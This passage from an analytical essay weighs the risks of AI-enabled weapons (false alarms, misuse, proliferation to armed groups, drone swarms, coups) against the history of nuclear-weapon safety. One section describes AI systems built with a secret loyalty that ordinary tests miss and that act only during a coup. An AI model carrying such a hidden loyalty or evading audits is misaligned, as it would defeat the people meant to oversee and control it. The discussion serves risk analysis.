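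Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, warns that AI could increase false alarms, give leaders less time to decide and make governments less confident that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. Even without any error, a country that believed a rival's AI could find its hidden missiles might feel pressure to fire them before losing them. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. These warnings are based on reasoning rather than measurement, and AI could also help analysts recognise false alarms.

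A false alarm in 1983 shows how much a person's judgment can contribute. On September 26, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five, and reported a malfunction. Scharre explains that the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. Petrov doubted the computer because of his own understanding of what a first strike would look like, and he would not have had that reason for doubt if the system had falsely reported 500 missiles.

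More accurate warning software could lead officers to doubt its alarms less often, even though they would still need to. Suppose the chance of a real surprise attack is 1 in 10,000 a year, and a warning system detects every attack but also gives one false alarm per decade. Only about one alarm in 1,000 would then be real. If AI reduced false alarms to one per century, about 99% of alarms would still be false. But most officers would never have seen a false alarm, and they would have only minutes to decide whether an alarm was real.

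## How AI weapons could be misused

Misuse is the deliberate use of a working weapon for a purpose that is unlawful or that its builder did not intend. It differs from accidents that nobody wants, such as a false alarm or an attack on the wrong truck. If a drone kills a politician on a rival's orders, it has not malfunctioned, so its error rate can't be used to estimate how often such killings will happen.

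### Why testing cannot measure misuse

To misuse a weapon, a person must intend to misuse it, obtain it and make it work. Engineers on a test range can estimate only whether the weapon will work. People's intentions change when a government falls or a war begins, and access depends on what exporters, smugglers and thieves do years after the design is finished.

Better reliability prevents accidents, but it also helps anyone who misuses the weapon. Suppose engineers improve a drone so that it finds its target 95% of the time instead of 50%. An army that follows the law will kill fewer bystanders with it, but an assassin who uses it will also be nearly twice as likely to succeed.

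Poor reliability offers little protection against misuse. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, considers a weapon that works 80% of the time good enough by military standards and notes that an attacker could send three instead of one. If their failures were independent, at least one would succeed 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³). Drones running the same software may fail together, which would lower that figure. But an attacker who doesn't care about bystanders can ignore many errors that would worry an army that obeys the law of war, so a drone could be good enough for terrorists years before it is good enough for such an army.

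Russell thinks both sides of the debate have paid too much attention to accuracy. American and British diplomats have argued that automatic targeting would protect civilians by making attacks more precise. He replies that this argument assumes people will use autonomous weapons much as they use piloted drones. If more groups use them, more often and for other purposes, more civilians could die even if each attack is more accurate.

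Users can often remove the safeguards that builders add. Paterson and Khalil report in *The ungoverned sky* (2026) that people can disable the software that keeps commercial drones out of restricted areas. In November 2025 DJI, the Chinese company with about 70% of the consumer drone market, announced that it would replace these limits with warnings.

### Spread to armed groups

AI weapons need no rare materials. Shops sell the cameras, small computers and airframes, and anyone who has the software can copy it. An enemy can also recover the software from wreckage. Ukrainian investigators did so in Zaporizhzhia, according to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026).

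Armed groups have adopted ordinary drones quickly. Hamas used more than 100 modified commercial drones in its attack on Israel on October 7, 2023. In Mali, a rebel group has carried out at least 12 armed drone attacks since July 2024, according to Lawfare. The group now has some drones that operators steer through a fibre-optic cable, which makes them harder to jam. Russian and Ukrainian forces use the same kind of drone, so the rebels are probably learning from that war. Militants also learn from each other. Finabel (2026) traces the spread of drone know-how from the Middle East to jihadist groups in the Sahel.

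These cases show that armed groups copy armies, but no armed group is publicly confirmed to have attacked with a drone that chose its own target. A likely reason, given by Paterson and Khalil, is that developing autonomous navigation takes advanced programming, specialist knowledge and somewhere to test, whereas anyone can buy a 3D printer and download a design for a drone part.

A group could avoid that work by buying a finished weapon. Australia's ABC found Chinese suppliers advertising attack drones on the shopping site Alibaba as pesticide sprayers or survey aircraft. The suppliers' private catalogues described the same drones as capable of "autonomous locking of targets", including people, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Alibaba says it bans weapons sales, and it removed listings after the investigation. 3DTested cautions that the sellers might not have shipped what they advertised.

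Any estimate of when armed groups will have working autonomous weapons is a guess. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects no sudden transformation and thinks AI is more likely to help terrorists with propaganda, recruitment and planning.

### Russian developers who used Claude

AI models may be reducing the programming skill needed to build weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a small team in Russia that used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The team began the project, called "DronDoc" or "Serafim", in mid-May. It designed the drones to coordinate, select targets and detonate without human approval. One of the target categories was "person". The team trained a recogniser on combat footage from Ukraine that it had collected online. It tested the software in simulation and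 loaded some of it onto circuit boards, but Anthropic does not describe any flight.

Anthropic thinks the developers were probably freelancers rather than part of the Russian state. It could not verify their claim that they had received money from the defence ministry and other state bodies. If the claim is true, the case looks more like ordinary arms development than the spread of weapons to private groups. The developers misused Claude, whose terms forbid weapons development, but they had not yet misused a weapon.

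A group in northern Yemen used Claude to do the work of software engineers on a guided rocket. A test launch apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic banned the group's accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

Anthropic's account is unusually direct evidence because the company could read what these users asked for. But it covers only Anthropic's own models and a selection of notable cases. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, points out that the company gave no broader figures on the scale of misuse. The cases show that people are trying to build such weapons with AI, but not how many.

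Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested how well several AI models could write guidance software for a simulated drone. The drone had to follow a vehicle that someone had already marked on the first camera image. With software by Claude Opus 5, the best performer, it hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of launches and a moving one on 47%. Its hit rate over all nine levels of difficulty was 20%. No model's software could reliably guide the drone to a vehicle that was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys.

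Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, scored only 1.6% overall. That gap matters because a company can ban a customer from its own service but cannot take back a downloaded model. Anthropic expects the gap to close. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said models had been less useful for drone and missile software a year earlier. But simulated flights are weak evidence about real ones, and Anthropic did not measure how much faster or better a real group would work with AI. A group would still need materials and somewhere to build.

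AI could also help people make chemical, biological or cyber weapons. Anthropic's report on misuse describes hackers who automated much of their work and scientists whose research could serve either medicine or weapons, though Anthropic does not accuse those scientists of intending harm. This danger is related to that of AI weapons but separate from it. The AI helps create the weapon rather than direct it at targets, so the danger would exist even if no army fielded an AI weapon.

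### Assassination and deniable attacks

A person flying a drone by radio has to stay in contact with it until the attack, and the signal can reveal where they are. If the drone can find its target on its own, the attacker can leave before it strikes. Attackers who expect to escape may be harder to deter, and a government that ordered a killing could deny it more easily.

Paterson and Khalil list several attempts to kill politicians with drones. Two drones carrying explosives failed to kill Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in 2018. Iraqi insurgents attacked the prime minister's home with drones in 2021. In October 2025, police in Belgium foiled a plot to attack elected officials with a drone. None of these cases is known to have involved a drone that chose its own target.

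Ordinary drones can already be hard to trace. In 2024 the American military reported some 350 drone intrusions at its sites, and investigators spent weeks trying to identify the operators without success. An attacker who knows where a politician will be speaking can program a simple drone to fly there. AI helps an attacker most when the victim is moving or the attacker doesn't know exactly where the victim will be.

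Nobody knows how many more assassinations AI drones would cause. A drone would have to recognise one face from the air, perhaps in a crowd, and bodyguards would adapt. Attackers could also deny responsibility, and a government that blamed the wrong country might retaliate against it.

### Repression and the seizure of power

A ruler who wants to crush a protest or overturn an election needs soldiers who will obey. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners attempting a coup sent troops into Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal does not always prevent violence. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, but other units carried out the massacre.

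Suppose a ruler needs ten units to carry out a crackdown, and each unit's commander has an 80% chance of obeying. If the commanders decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). If the ruler can use ten groups of armed drones directed through one control system, only one person may need to obey. The 11% is only an illustration, because real commanders influence each other and rulers promote loyal ones.

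In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to that leader personally. Someone involved in building military AI could give it a secret loyalty, which ordinary tests might miss because the system would behave normally until the coup. Or a few people could have sole access to the most capable AI and use it to plan the coup, break into computer systems or design new weapons.

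Proposed safeguards against AI-assisted coups include auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, training them not to help with coups, and making sure that no single person directs enough military AI to stage one. The training may be the hardest of these to apply to weapons. In a coup, each side may claim to be the lawful government, so software that obeys only lawful orders would have to determine which claim is right. Software that refused orders too readily could also fail its own army in a war.

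No coup has yet relied on AI weapons, but there is better evidence that governments use AI to find opponents. Anthropic describes a surveillance platform that a user designed with Claude's help for a state intelligence service in Mali. The platform covers the country's three mobile networks, with roughly 25 million SIM cards, and can write a dossier on any phone number. The user had the warrant requirement for these dossiers removed. The platform runs on local AI models, so banning the user's account did not shut it down. A government with such a system would already have much of the information it needed to send armed drones after its opponents.

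The argument that AI weapons could make coups easier depends mainly on a guess that governments will automate force so fully that people can no longer stop a coup by refusing to take part. Today's drones need people to load, launch and repair them, and those people can refuse. A flying drone also cannot arrest anyone or occupy a ministry. But even partial automation would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs.

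### Mass attacks by a few people

Russell's main fear is that autonomous weapons will become cheap weapons of mass destruction. A piloted drone usually occupies an operator until it hits something. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Operation Spiderweb used 117 drones and as many operators. If no one has to supervise each drone, a handful of people could launch thousands.

He imagines a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. He suggests that a shipping container could hold a million of them. That is roughly plausible, since a 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, or 67 cubic centimetres per drone, although this leaves no room for packaging or launching equipment. Drones this small could carry only tiny batteries, so the attackers would have to release them close to their victims.

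Cost also limits the size of an attack. If each drone cost $100, a million would cost $100 million, which many governments could afford but few terrorist groups could. A thousand would cost $100,000. An attack that kills hundreds is therefore easier to imagine in the near future than one that kills a million.

Russell also worries that attackers could choose to kill only certain people, such as every male between 12 and 60 in a city or every member of an ethnic or religious group. A camera cannot detect someone's religion, so the software would have to rely on clothing, addresses or a list of faces, and would make many mistakes. People willing to commit such a massacre might accept those mistakes. Unlike a nuclear attack, the killing could grow gradually from ten deaths to 100,000, with no obvious point at which other countries would respond.

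Some of the components for such an attack exist. Companies routinely fly more than 3,000 quadcopters together in aerial displays, though those follow planned routes, carry no explosives and face no enemy. The DronDoc team was trying to build an armed swarm. But nobody has shown that thousands of tiny drones could find and kill people in a real city, and Russell calls his container scenario speculative.

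### The 2015 open letter and what has happened since

In July 2015 AI researchers warned of most of these uses in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*, which now has 34,378 signatures. They predicted that an arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. Autonomous weapons would then become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for every significant military power to mass-produce. It would be only a matter of time before terrorists, dictators and warlords had them too.

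The letter was right that such weapons were feasible within years rather than decades, while many arms-control campaigners expected them to take 20 to 30 years. In November 2017, Russia's ambassador to the UN talks told Russell that they could not exist for another 25 or 30 years, but Russia deployed the V2U less than eight years later.

An arms race also seems to be under way. The United States describes military AI as a race, and Russia and Ukraine are both fielding weapons with growing autonomy. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* reports that countries are making and exporting missiles and armed drones at much higher rates than before. But most of the drones that have spread are remotely piloted, a type the letter explicitly excluded from its warning.

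The predictions about misuse have mostly not come true so far. Terrorists and would-be assassins use drones, but apparently not autonomous ones, and no government is known to have used autonomous weapons to control its population or kill an ethnic group. The closest case may be the use of the Kargu-2 drone in Libya, where it arrived despite a UN arms embargo. Russell cites this as an unlawful attack on retreating fighters, but fighters who retreat without surrendering usually remain lawful targets, and it is disputed whether the drone acted autonomously.

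"Only a matter of time" has no deadline, so these 11 years cannot prove the letter wrong. They suggest that armies can have autonomous weapons for some time before terrorists do, but the first well-documented attacks are too recent to tell how long.

### Whether ordinary drones already allow most of this

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, told The Cipher Brief that militants can already turn commercial drones into deadly weapons. Bata and Figueiredo (2026) support this in *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, attributing the rapid spread of drones among Myanmar's armed groups to commercial parts, freely available knowledge and improvised production. None of these depends on AI weapons, so banning AI weapons would not remove them.

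AI could still make ordinary drones more dangerous. If Kateryna Bondar's rough estimate for Ukraine applied to an armed group, automatic guidance would raise its hits from about 3 in 20 drones to about 15 in 20. It would also make jamming less effective at protecting airports and public events, though fibre-optic drones do this too.

The objection is much weaker for repression and mass attacks. A ruler with 10,000 piloted drones, or anyone who wants to launch that many at once, needs thousands of pilots who are willing to kill. Autonomy removes that need in a way that better piloted drones would not.

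### Whether one country's restraint can slow the spread

Horowitz also considers the spread of drones to militant groups inevitable. Suppose 12 countries build AI weapons and each has a 5% chance per year of letting a working design reach an armed group. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one design gets out in a given year is about 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). That falls only to 43% if one country stops, but to about 26% if six do.

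Some countries contribute more than others to the spread of these weapons. Iran's support helped Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis build their drone forces, so restraint by a government that arms militants would matter more than restraint by one that doesn't. Spies also have more reason to steal designs from a leading developer. Anthropic reports that Russian-linked spies took a complete software kit for a drone's vision system from its maker. A country can keep its weapons and still reduce this danger by guarding its designs and limiting exports, but it can do little to stop others from using civilian parts or weapons that its rivals leave on the battlefield.

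Deciding not to build AI weapons reduces the risk of misuse most when the threat is a country's own government. A state that never builds a large autonomous force cannot turn one against its citizens, whatever its rivals do. Most arguments about the spread of AI weapons concern enemies and terrorists, but a democracy deciding whether to build them also has to consider who might control them after a future election or coup.

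## What the builders of nuclear weapons did not know

People who argue for waiting assume that builders should understand a weapon's dangers before building it. The Americans who built the first nuclear weapons did not meet that standard. They ruled out one terrifying danger by calculation but learned of others only after an explosion or an accident.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

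In the summer of 1942, a handful of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. Fusion of light nuclei releases energy, so each reaction would heat the air around it. If that heat set off enough further reactions, the fusion could spread through the whole atmosphere.

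J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became director of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. They concluded that they needed more experiments to be sure, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). Meanwhile Hans Bethe, the future head of theory at Los Alamos, did a calculation. In a 1991 interview transcribed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and said that Teller was quickly convinced.

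Bethe had to rely on theory because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Nobody had yet measured this on July 16, 1945, when the project exploded the first nuclear bomb, in the Trinity test in New Mexico.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret report, LA-602, in August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They compared two rates. Burning air gains energy from fusion and loses it mainly as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The ratio of the two is the safety factor:

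safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain

If the safety factor is above 1, the air loses energy faster than it gains it, and the fire goes out. Where the physicists lacked data, they assumed the most dangerous plausible value, such as that energetic nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they touch. Even then, energy losses "always overcompensate the gains", according to their report's summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. But the safety factor fell as the air got hotter, reaching about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees.

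The report called this margin disquieting, but no bomb could come close to heating enough air to that temperature. By the report's reasoning, the hot air would have to fill a ball about 57 metres in radius, because energetic particles would escape from a smaller one. Heating the nuclei in that much air to 100 billion degrees would take roughly 20,000 megatons, about a million times the energy of Trinity. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.) The hot electrons in such a large fireball would also lose energy to light much faster, widening the margin.

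At the end of the report, the three physicists acknowledged that some more complicated form of burning might sustain itself. They thought the complexity of their argument and the lack of experimental data made further work highly desirable. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to get the missing data. Its measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the three physicists had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, checked whether a bomb could ignite the oceans. They found that even if seawater contained 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it does, igniting it would take a bomb of about 20 million megatons.

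The physicists' work was good by almost any standard. Three years before the test, they asked whether a bomb could start a chain reaction in the air. They made pessimistic assumptions and said where they might be wrong. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Bethe (1946) called public concern about a chain reaction in air or water "very well taken", although by 1991 he called the idea "absolute nonsense". The weakness of the work was that the written argument and the measurements both came after Trinity. As the flawed-argument formula implies, most of any remaining risk on the day of the test came from the chance that the theory was mistaken.

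### The disputed limit of three in a million

Compton is often said to have set a limit on the risk of igniting the atmosphere. The story comes from an interview with him that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. According to Philip Ball in Nautilus, Buck wrote that Compton would let the project proceed only if the calculated chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Horgan reports the figure as slightly less than one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

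Bethe rejected any such figure, writing, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He thought Buck had misunderstood Compton. Ball wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of Compton's quotes repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. The limit is therefore poor evidence of how the project made its decision.

A limit of three in a million would also have been less strict than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all is an expected loss of about 6,900 lives, not counting future generations. Someone could accept that risk to end a war that was killing millions of people a year, but it is large enough that a few physicists arguably should not have accepted it on everyone's behalf. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, later wrote that he had found no evidence that they told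 the president about the risk. In Germany, Hitler did hear about it. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the possibility.

### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. Scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. The actual yield was 15 megatons.

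The usual explanation involves the bomb's fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which produces tritium when it absorbs a neutron. Tritium is another heavy form of hydrogen, and it fuses easily with deuterium. The rest was mostly lithium-7, which the designers supposedly expected to contribute little. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 into helium and tritium and leave a neutron over:

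⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

Brookings' *Castle Bravo* likewise attributes the error to scientists' failure to realise how much the lithium fuel would add to the yield.

The lithium-7 explanation may be wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call it "false". The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) says the reasons for the miscalculation are still classified. Outsiders therefore do not know what caused the error, though they know how large it was.

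The designers had at least allowed for a larger explosion. *Castle Bravo*, a US government history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), reports that the staff running the test asked Los Alamos for the maximum possible yield, and that 11 days before the test the laboratory sent an upper limit of about 15 megatons. The staff's policy was to protect people against the maximum yield and equipment only against the most probable one. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, assumed an even higher limit when deciding how far away aircraft should stay, which may have saved the crews' lives.

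Fallout, the radioactive debris that drops from the cloud, did most of the harm. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that it would have reached inhabited islands even at the predicted yield, because the cloud's size depends little on the yield. A 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud nearly as large.

The planners' worst mistake was to rely too much on an earlier test. In November 1952 they had exploded Mike, a 10.4-megaton device, at nearby Eniwetok Atoll. They did not know how fallout from so large an explosion would behave, so they first moved the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, onto a ship. Mike left surprisingly little fallout on the islands, and most of the debris seemed to disperse high in the atmosphere. Partly for that reason, and partly to save money, the planners tried to avoid evacuating anyone for Bravo. But Bravo's debris came down much sooner than they expected.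 They had put the bomb on the reef because its instruments needed solid ground, and the explosion threw up pulverised coral, which falls quickly.

*The Bravo Accident*, an older account, blames an unexpected shift in the wind. Kunkle and Ristvet disagree. They found that the forecast was within the normal margin of error. On either account, the planners were responsible for a narrow safety margin. When the weather outlook worsened the night before the test, the task force ordered its ships 50 miles farther out to sea but did not move the islanders. General Percy Clarkson commanded the task force, and Alvin Graves of Los Alamos was its scientific director.

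Kunkle and Ristvet write that about 665 islanders were overexposed to radiation. The National Security Archive reports that American forces evacuated 236 islanders and 28 American personnel, and that the people of Rongelap and Utirik atolls waited two days for help. Fallout also contaminated 23 men on a Japanese fishing boat 14 miles outside the danger area, which officials had drawn to keep out spies rather than to protect people from radiation. One of the fishermen, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September of liver disease that the radiation may have made worse. The National Security Archive also cites a National Cancer Institute projection that fallout might account for 55% of cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and neighbouring Ailinginae.

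The planners had seriously considered dangers much less familiar than fallout. Before Mike, oceanographers and engineers spent two days in Chicago discussing whether the explosion could cause an underwater landslide and a tsunami. They judged the chance too small to justify major changes, and no tsunami followed. Fallout injured people in 1954, but American scientists had already detected it 423 miles from a test in 1948.

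### Starfish Prime

On July 9, 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 km above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. It was part of a series that President Kennedy had approved, partly to learn how nuclear explosions in space would affect radar and missiles. Scientists knew from smaller tests in 1958 that such an explosion could leave electrons trapped in the Earth's magnetic field. Some astronomers, including Bernard Lovell in Britain, objected in advance, but American advisers expected the added radiation to be slight and to fade quickly.

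The radiation belt created by the 1962 Starfish Prime nuclear test was unexpectedly intense, and some of it lasted for years. It damaged at least six satellites, including Britain's first, Ariel 1. The explosion also produced an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that can overload electrical equipment, and this put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away. Physicists knew about such pulses, but this one was much stronger than they had expected, and they only worked out why afterwards.

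Starfish Prime is a reasonable argument for testing, since it revealed both effects without a war and, as far as anyone knows, without killing anyone. But American forces had already fielded missiles with that type of warhead. For several years, commanders could have used it at high altitude without knowing that it might disable their own satellites and electrical equipment.

### Nuclear winter

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that fires after a nuclear war would produce enough smoke to block much of the sunlight. The next year Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues estimated that a 5,000-megaton war could cool the interiors of continents to between −15 and −25°C, an effect they called nuclear winter. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 50,000 warheads between them.

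Scientists had come close to the idea of nuclear winter 30 years earlier. In 1952 an Air Force officer, Norair Lulejian, and an astronomer studied whether particles from the Mike explosion could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, and found no appreciable chance that they would. Kunkle and Ristvet call the resulting reports the first description of nuclear winter theory. That seems too generous, because the later theory depends on smoke from burning cities, which a test on a coral island does not produce. The 1952 answer was probably right about Mike, but governments were building thousands of bombs to drop on cities, and apparently nobody calculated what the smoke would do.

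Military habits may have contributed. The political scientist Lynn Eden found that American planners estimated the damage from blast but left out the damage from fire, which was large, because they thought it too hard to predict.

Nuclear winter is the main predicted environmental effect of nuclear war, and after more than 40 years of research, scientists still disagree about how severe it would be. More detailed climate models in the mid-1980s predicted milder cooling, while several since 2007 have again predicted severe cooling and famine. The severity depends largely on how much soot burning cities would produce and how high it would rise, which nobody can test at full scale.

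### Goldsboro and the limits of 1968

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb came down by parachute, and on the way most of its arming steps took place as if the crew had dropped it on purpose. A switch the crew had left on "safe" stayed there, and the bomb did not explode.

Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the bomb's engineering, reviewed the accident in 1969. He concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe, and that a short circuit as the plane broke up could plausibly have armed the bomb.

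Engineers also worried about the ordinary explosive inside each weapon. It has to go off at several points at almost the same instant to squeeze the nuclear core evenly, but a crash or a bullet would probably set it off at one point. Engineers call a weapon one-point safe if an explosion that starts at one point produces almost no nuclear yield. American laboratories began testing for this in the mid-1950s. By 1960 Los Alamos had doubts about some weapons already in the stockpile, and ran a series of tiny nuclear experiments to check them.

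In 1968 Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, set numerical limits:

| Situation | Highest acceptable chance of a nuclear explosion |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and handling | 1 in a billion per weapon over its lifetime |
| An accident, such as a crash or fire | 1 in a million per accident |
| The explosive goes off at one point | 1 in a million of a nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT |

The limits look extreme for a single weapon but less so for a whole stockpile. The United States had about 30,000 warheads at the time. If each had a 1 in a billion chance of exploding by itself, the chance that any of them would do so was about 1 in 33,000.

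Nobody could prove through testing that a bomb met these limits. By the 3/*n* rule, engineers would have needed about three million crashes without a nuclear explosion to support the accident limit. They relied on simple, separate barriers instead. One device blocks the firing circuit until it receives a unique signal. Another part, which the bomb needs for a nuclear explosion, is designed to fail early in a fire. If two independent barriers each fail in 1 accident out of 1,000, both fail in 1 out of a million. The first American bomb with this kind of system entered service in the late 1970s, more than 30 years after Trinity. Older bombs stayed in service alongside it.

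### Which of these dangers AI weapons resemble

Advocates of slower AI development sometimes cite the fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* examines the history behind one such comparison. The comparison fits AI weapons badly because ignition was unusually easy to rule out. The physicists had to compare two rates that followed known laws, and they could overestimate the danger wherever they were unsure. No similar calculation limits how often a drone will mistake a tractor for a tank, especially when an enemy is trying to cause the mistake.

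Physics can still limit how much harm one AI weapon does. A drone whose battery lets it fly only 20 km cannot hurt anyone 100 km away, whatever its software does. Engineers can calculate this limit before the first flight without understanding the software. The limit is much less reassuring for a fleet of 10,000 drones, and it does not limit how another government might respond to an attack.

Mistakes in choosing targets are more like Castle Bravo, where planners applied a good result from one explosion to another with a different fuel in a different place. An army would repeat their mistake if its drones did well over open fields and it then relaxed its precautions over a town. It could also copy what the task force did well, which was to base its plans for people's safety on the highest plausible figure. If testers expect a drone to attack the wrong target 1% of the time but cannot rule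 out 5%, commanders should use 5% when deciding whether to send it near civilians.

An unintended war between drone fleets is more like nuclear winter, because both arise when many weapons are used together. Nobody described the danger of smoke from a nuclear war until nuclear arsenals were already large. Researchers have at least described the danger from drone fleets before the fleets are large. But AI weapons may have other effects that nobody has thought of yet.

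Goldsboro is a more hopeful comparison. Armies could set numerical limits for AI weapons now, before they have tens of thousands of these weapons, and enforce some of the limits with simple barriers. A separate circuit that disarms a drone outside its assigned area works much like the barriers in a bomb. Barriers do less to stop a drone from attacking the wrong target inside that area. A bomb's firing circuit can wait for one unmistakable signal, but a drone has no such signal to confirm that the people below are soldiers.

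AI weapons also differ from nuclear weapons in a way that favours building them. When one drone fails, it usually kills a few people at most, so an army can learn from failures in a way that nuclear engineers could never have accepted. That advantage shrinks as more drones run the same software, because a single fault can then make many of them fail at once.

### Why survival is weak evidence of safety

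For a danger like atmospheric ignition, the world's survival of nuclear weapons that nobody fully understood is no evidence that it can survive AI weapons too. If the air had caught fire, nobody would be here to discuss it. Survivors would be alive whether the chance of disaster had been one in a billion or one in two, so they cannot infer the chance from their survival. Philosophers dispute how far this argument goes. Even without it, about 2,000 nuclear tests without ignition would support only the conclusion that the chance was below 0.15% per test. The physics gives much better grounds than this record for confidence that a test would not ignite the atmosphere.

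A nuclear explosion at Goldsboro would have left plenty of people to record it, so the absence of such disasters is evidence of safety, though not much. The Pentagon has listed 32 serious accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. If every accident carried the same risk, that record would support a chance of a nuclear explosion below about 9% per accident, which is 90,000 times the 1968 limit. The evidence is even weaker because some of the bombs did not have their nuclear cores installed at the time.

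The public record also leaves out many near misses. Jones's memo on Goldsboro did not become public until 2013, and the Soviet Union never published a comparable list of accidents. Anyone who judges the danger from published cases will probably underestimate it.

The lack of a nuclear war since 1945 does little to show how large the risk of one was, even if some people are right that nuclear weapons were worth that risk because they prevented another world war. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 0.1% a year, the world would have had a 92% chance of getting through the 81 years since then without one (0.999⁸¹). At 1% a year, it would have had a 44% chance. The second yearly risk is ten times the first, but it makes the peaceful outcome only about half as likely. For a long time, the lack of a major war will also do little to show how dangerous AI weapons are. If they had a 1% chance each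 year of starting one, the first ten years would still pass without one about 90% of the time.

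## Weapons given up or banned before wide use

American leaders kept building nuclear weapons despite large gaps in what they knew about the dangers. But in 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up the country's biological weapons, citing their unpredictable effects. His decision is the best evidence that uncertainty about a weapon's effects can lead a government to give it up, but Nixon had other reasons, and most of them don't apply well to AI weapons.

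### Nixon's decision on biological weapons

When Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, the United States had spent almost 30 years developing them, according to Meselson's *The Problem of Biological Weapons* (2001). In the 1950s, researchers planned anthrax attacks on Soviet cities. To work out how many bombs they would need, they secretly released non-infectious aerosols 173 times in Minneapolis, St. Louis and Winnipeg. A factory in Arkansas began making biological agents in 1954, and in 1968 the military tested weapons on animals in the South Pacific. Nixon therefore gave up weapons that the country had already built, tested and stockpiled, rather than holding off building them until someone understood them.

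In April 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for the review of chemical and biological weapons that preceded Nixon's decision, partly because he expected criticism of both to grow, according to Wampler's *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001). Government departments then argued over options ranging from keeping the whole biological programme to abolishing it.

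By late October most of them wanted to keep only defensive research. The State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, notes for a meeting on October 30, call the weapons' effectiveness and controllability "admittedly questionable". The notes list only the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, as possible supporters of an offensive capability. According to the notes, the country could quickly resume production if it kept a factory ready, so giving up the weapons seemed to involve little loss and to be fairly easy to reverse.

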